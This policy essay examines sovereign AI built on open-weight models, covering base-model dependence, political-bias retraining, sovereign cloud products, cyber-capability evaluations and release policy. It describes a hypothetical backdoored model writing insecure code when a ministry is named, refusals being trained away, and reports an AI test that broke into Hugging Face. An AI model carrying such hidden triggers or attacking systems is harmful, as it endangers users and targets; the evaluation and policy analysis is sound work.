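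Diversifying is easier with base models, because an office can keep several on the same servers and switch between them. The concern is that the next generation may be less open. Meta has withheld the weights of its new Muse Spark, and Chavez reports that Alibaba is signalling a more closed approach to Qwen. National programmes could fill part of the gap. The Korean consortium released A.X K1 under a permissive licence, so a government elsewhere could use it as a base without permission from Washington, Beijing or Seoul. Chavez names Japan, India, Germany and South Korea as countries trying to build frontier models, but CNAS says all the national models trained from scratch so far lag far behind the frontier.

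Dependence on Chinese base models has grown from almost nothing. Before 2025, Singapore's SEA-LION was the only project in the index that used Qwen. Four more adopted it during 2025, one each quarter: two in Thailand, one in Uganda and K2-Think in the UAE. An Egyptian project has since done the same. Chavez estimates that if this pace continued, Chinese weights could underlie about 25% of new national models by the end of 2027. K2-Think came out months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a large American-backed data centre project, so the UAE was relying on the United States for chips and on a Chinese company for the base of its flagship model.

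Kazakhstan is more exposed than Uganda, whose copy of Qwen will keep working whatever Alibaba decides. American export controls delayed the chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and its national model, AlemLLM, reportedly uses a proprietary Chinese base built by 01.AI, which also gave direct technical support. Kazakhstan may still need 01.AI's cooperation to improve the model.

### Bias and flaws in the base model

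Running a model locally doesn't change what it learned in training. Moonshot has not disclosed Kimi K3's training data, as NVIDIA notes in its catalogue entry for the model. A government that builds on a model with undisclosed training data can't check that data for propaganda or determine why the model avoids a subject.

In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested several models for political neutrality. Most of them work at Thomson Reuters, the information company, which set out to build its own model for legal, tax and news work from a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen. On their test, where a higher score is better, that version of Qwen scored 51.5, Kimi K3 33.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 31.3, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 82.8. But GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 91.0. A buyer should therefore test the particular model rather than judge it by its country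 of origin.

The company then continued training Qwen on its own data, changing all the weights. Neutrality rose from 51.5 to 97.3. The final training run cost less than $450,000, though the whole programme, including staff and reusable research, cost about $40 million. The team had 368 chips and at most three dozen engineers and scientists. Many governments could afford a programme of this size, so the result is good evidence that a state can change the political slant of its base model.

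The evidence that continued training improves everyday performance enough to justify the work is weaker. The score on tax questions rose from 85.1 to 87.9, but Kimi K3 scored 88.3 without any of this training, so a tax office with enough hardware could have matched the gain by downloading a newer model. The coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The researchers also retrained a separate version, mainly to change its values. Its neutrality score rose to 85.3, but its score on adversarial safety tests fell from 95.9 to 78.8. A government could use the same method to remove another country's politics from a model or to add its own, but it would have to check the model's safeguards again afterwards.

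Hidden flaws are harder to deal with than visible bias. Suppose someone had trained a model to write insecure code whenever a request mentioned a particular ministry. Tests that never named the ministry would miss the flaw, and nobody could be sure that further training had removed it. Chen and colleagues accept that an organisation building on open weights cannot control the data used to train them.

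Fully open models are the most direct route to sovereign AI. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model should count as fully open and sovereign only if outsiders can rebuild it from public data through public steps. K2-Think, ALLaM and BgGPT fail this test because the developers of their base models kept the training data secret. Of the six national programmes, Apertus comes closest to passing because its developers published its data and training methods.

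Lin and colleagues trained a small model to their standard with a handful of chips, but it only sorts search results by relevance, and they expect early systems to combine such components with proprietary ones. Publication also allows only partial inspection. The Korean team trained A.X K1 on about 10 trillion tokens, far more than any group of auditors could read. For now, a state that wants a model it can inspect has to accept a weaker one, which may be reasonable for translating court files but unwise for defending a power grid against hackers.

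### Sovereignty as a product

American companies now sell products meant to address these worries. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026), a study from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compares what five of them offer. NVIDIA sells complete data centres, often run by a national telephone company, and the study found such projects in 25 countries. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14% of NVIDIA's revenue. Buyers get hardware in their own country and can run NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models on it. Switching to another make of chip later could require rewriting a lot of code.

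Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell sovereign clouds with three levels of separation. In the lightest, the American company runs everything but keeps the data in the region and may let the customer hold the encryption keys. In the middle version, a local company takes over operations. The French firm Thales, for instance, controls S3NS, which runs on Google's technology and aims to put data beyond the reach of American courts. The strictest version runs disconnected on the customer's premises and is used mostly for defence and intelligence.

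The lighter versions protect data better than continuity of service. Microsoft and Amazon promise to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues take as an implicit admission that American law still reaches them. A lawsuit would have done little for Fable 5's customers, who lost the model within hours in June. Only a disconnected system with the model already installed would have kept running, and the study raises doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are.

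OpenAI offers the least control over the model. Its OpenAI for Countries programme, with 18 initiatives under way by June 2026, gives governments locally adapted versions of ChatGPT and, in about half the cases, a part in the Stargate data centre project. Governments can't inspect or modify the underlying model. They can't count on the data centres either, since OpenAI chose to shelve its British Stargate project. In return they get a stronger model than any they could download, which they can use for work where an open model isn't good enough.

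Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these services shift dependence more than they remove it, and recommend open models as one way to keep a choice of suppliers. A ministry can combine the two approaches by running an open-weight model on S3NS. It still relies on Google's technology, but it can keep a copy of the weights and move the model to another provider.

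## Tests of misuse risk and the case against releasing weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, whether a ministry or a criminal group, can run it wherever they like. Premise 5, that the gain from open weights outweighs the harm misuse adds, depends on how much the copy helps the criminal group. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives a short version of the misuse argument. A company that runs a closed model can watch for attacks, ban users, improve its filters when someone gets round them, and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses all of these options. The model still refuses some requests, but further training can remove the refusals, and anyone who does this can share the altered copy without the developer knowing.

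The controls a developer loses by releasing weights matter little for a weak model, but they matter more as models get better at finding software flaws or planning work with pathogens. The argument therefore applies only above some level of capability, which most open models don't reach.

Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, accepts most of this reasoning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, advises developers to judge a model by what a skilled team could get out of it after modifying it, and to set a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. It also explains that the cost of running a very large model gives limited protection, because one professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users.

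### Where to start counting

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds. If attacks would cost a country €50 million a year without a release and €52 million with it, the marginal risk is €2 million a year.

The two sides measure the added risk of a release against different baselines. Supporters of open weights compare a new model with those already online, so a slightly better model adds slightly more risk. Critics compare it with a world in which the most capable models are closed and have their safeguards on. They also add up the risk from successive releases. Ten releases that each raise the expected harm by 5% raise it by 63% in total, though each looked harmless compared with the one before. Tse and colleagues accept this point and advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

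Supporters can reply that if one developer withholds a model, another will soon publish something similar. Withholding a model would then delay access to its capabilities only for as long as that takes. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading Chinese open models of 2026, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute treats this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix flaws before everyone has similar tools.

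The answer also changes as models improve. Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 the US Commerce Department saw no immediate need for restrictions, but the department was judging much weaker models than today's.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, running code of the attacker's choosing, which amounts to taking over the target. The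 best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best closed models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

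The evaluators ran the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the figures compare the models' capabilities without the filters that an ordinary customer has to get past. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Kimi K3 is therefore more useful than its ranking suggests to an attacker who can't get an unfiltered closed model.

Both supporters and opponents of releasing weights can cite this result. Kimi K3 was modestly more capable than an open model that was already available, and it was well behind frontier models. But the evaluators also concluded that, given initial access, it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own.

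It is hard to tell from such tests how much damage real attackers would do. The simulated network was easier to attack because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers had put there on purpose. But the model worked alone, and a skilled criminal could help it past the step where it stalled or run it more often. At list prices, UK AISI put a full attempt at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. The tests also don't measure how many criminals would choose an open model over a stolen account on a closed one.

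### Later models and biology

The Kimi K3 result soon went out of date as a guide to open models. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in the company's own tests, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to news.baeke.info (2026). In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on the same benchmark with its system-level safeguards off. Mythos Preview was one of two closed models whose hacking skills had prompted international warnings in April. The comparison is rough because Z.ai and CAISI ran the benchmark separately, but it suggests that an open model had come close to that level within about four months. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on a broader index from the research group Epoch AI.

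GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, which makes it much cheaper for both a small ministry and a criminal group to run.

The public evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models with their safeguards on, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The result is good evidence that GLM-5.2 refuses less, but weak evidence that it would help anyone make a weapon. To show that, researchers would have to compare people who use the model with people who have only textbooks and the internet, and they can't safely test the most dangerous steps.

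### Meta's change of course

Meta's tests of its own models point to more serious danger. Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark when it launched the model in 2026. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining chemical, biological and cyber risks acceptable for a model running inside Meta AI, the company's own service. In July, Meta (2026) said it could not rule out that the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, would have "high risk" capabilities in the chemical and biological domain or in cybersecurity without mitigations. Meta released that version because it judged that several layers of protection reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

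The finding without mitigations matters more for open weights, because downloaded weights don't include the filters on Meta's servers and users can train away the refusals. The tests therefore gave Meta a safety reason to withhold the weights, in addition to any commercial one.

Meta has since published weights again, for a small model in August (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026) and for a much larger one, with 816 billion parameters, on 15 October (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The filters on Meta's service can't make the larger release safe, so the case for it has to be that the published model is less dangerous, that its built-in safeguards are hard to remove, or that attackers could already get similar help elsewhere. There is some support for the last argument. Lambert (2026),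 in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, considers Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some distance but still behind the best Chinese ones. If that also holds for hacking and biology, the release adds little marginal risk to that of the models already online, though it could look reckless when compared with a world without them.

These decisions affect many governments, because Llama is the most common base for national models. *Life After Llama* describes how developers who had built on Llama worried when Meta kept Muse Spark closed. Meta had championed open release, but it stopped supplying new open models for a time without any government ordering it to. A national programme that relies on one company for its base model therefore depends on that company's view of misuse as well as its business plans.

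### The July letters

Talk of an American ban on Chinese open models followed the release of Kimi K3. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, opposed restricting open models. It began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia and Palantir (Lichtenberg, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by early August. Mistral and Meta signed, and OpenAI joined later.

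The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They mainly argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that would stay hidden in a closed one, and that rules should address demonstrated harms. They also say that open weights drive "American sovereignty and prosperity". This gives other governments no assurance of access, because a US government that agreed with the signatories entirely could still restrict what foreigners download.

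Nearly 200 startups made a narrower request through the new Little Tech Association. According to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*, they asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which they said would put hundreds of companies out of business. Homeland Security Today's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* quotes their request to keep using open models "already available worldwide". This is the use conclusion, which doesn't depend on premise 5. Banning American startups from using these models would not reduce attackers' access to them.

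Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main worry was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if open competitors failed such tests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics have called the scrutiny of open models regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain.

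Open weights have helped defenders in at least one real attack. In July, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face is a software company with expert staff, so its success is weak evidence that a hospital could defend itself the same way. The argument that open weights help defenders also looks stronger for software, where one fix can protect every user who installs it, than for biology.

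### Tiered release

Several compromises would keep some of the benefits of openness at lower risk. A government should judge them by whether it ends up with a model that nobody else can switch off.

Z.ai tried the mildest compromise with GLM-5.3 by holding back the weights for two weeks and giving selected security partners access first (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence, so after two weeks any state, or anyone else, could have full control of its own copy.

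Two weeks is a short time to repair software. Z.ai and Chinese security teams had used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. When Z.ai announced the model, it had disclosed 53 and was keeping the other 2,383 secret. Anyone who later downloaded the model could search the same projects for unfixed flaws.

OpenAI and Anthropic use a permanent form of tiered access. Organisations must register to use their most capable hacking models, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes. This keeps the developer's controls in place, but the company can still cut off a registered government's access.

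Controlled download, which Tse and colleagues list among the options, comes closest to satisfying both sides. The developer would give the weights only to approved users, such as a government's cyber agency, which would run the model on its own machines. Nobody could switch the agency's model off remotely, and the public would not have access to it. But the developer, or its government, would decide who qualifies and could refuse to supply the next version. A single theft or leak would also make the weights public, so every approved government would have to keep the files secure.

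### Controls on hosting

Another approach is to regulate the companies that run open models for others. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department, proposes testing Chinese models, turning the results into standards, and restricting some models or uses. The Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting particular models, using powers it has already applied to Kaspersky's antivirus software and Chinese connected cars.

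A foreign ministry with its own servers would keep its model under hosting controls, but one that rents from an American cloud company might have to move at short notice. Attackers with their own hardware would also be unaffected, so hosting controls work better against casual misuse than against the well-equipped groups that worry critics most.

Developers can limit hosting too. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A small state that relies on such a company to host K3 may therefore depend indirectly on Moonshot's consent, even though anyone can download the weights.

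### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates developers and exempts those that release open models from some of its requirements. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the model's architecture and use, doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires of other developers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Kimi K3 might not qualify for the exemption, because the licence has to allow free use and distribution and Kimi K3's licence sets terms for large hosts.

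The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses to process that token. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so by this estimate a model of its design would exceed the threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, though the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

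The Act does not ban open release, even above the threshold. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but in practice that would stop new downloads and leave a ministry's existing copy running. This is good for sovereignty, but it means that testers have to find the danger before release, because a recall can't reach the copies that attackers already have.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

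Developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences. In the studies they review, models trained on filtered data resisted later attempts to restore the dangerous knowledge much better than models patched after training, and performed as well on unrelated tasks. A tax office's chatbot doesn't need to know much about viruses, so the office loses nothing by using a filtered model, and it keeps full control of its copy.

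The method is limited because someone can give a filtered model the missing documents when using it, and because researchers don't yet know exactly which training material produces which abilities. Filtering should also help less against hacking, since repairing code and attacking it require many of the same skills. A public health agency may also want the biology that the developer removed.

### Control at home, risk abroad

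Even a government that weighs benefits and harms carefully may publish too much, because it gains the control while people in every country share the risk. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's population funds a model that brings it €100 million in benefits and adds €1 billion in expected harm worldwide. If the harm is spread evenly across the world's population, the country bears €10 million of it and has a net gain of €90 million.

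The benefits also cross borders, because other governments can adapt the same model for free. If that is worth more than €900 million to them, the world gains from the release, but the gains and losses may not go to the same people. Tse and colleagues argue that the acceptable level of risk depends on how well a society can withstand attacks, so a release that is safe enough for a country with strong cyber defences may be too dangerous for one whose hospitals run old software. If the developer publishes the weights for the first country, it can't keep them from criminals who target the second.

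No existing body weighs these effects for everyone. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models leaves out open ones, and until 2026 UK AISI's published tests covered only American systems. Amodei argues that testing would have to be global to work, and would need China's agreement. The United States and nine other governments already share testing methods, and the Just Security article proposes extending this cooperation into standing joint assessments. A state that funds an open model could submit it to such an assessment before releasing the weights, which would give other countries some say in the decision.
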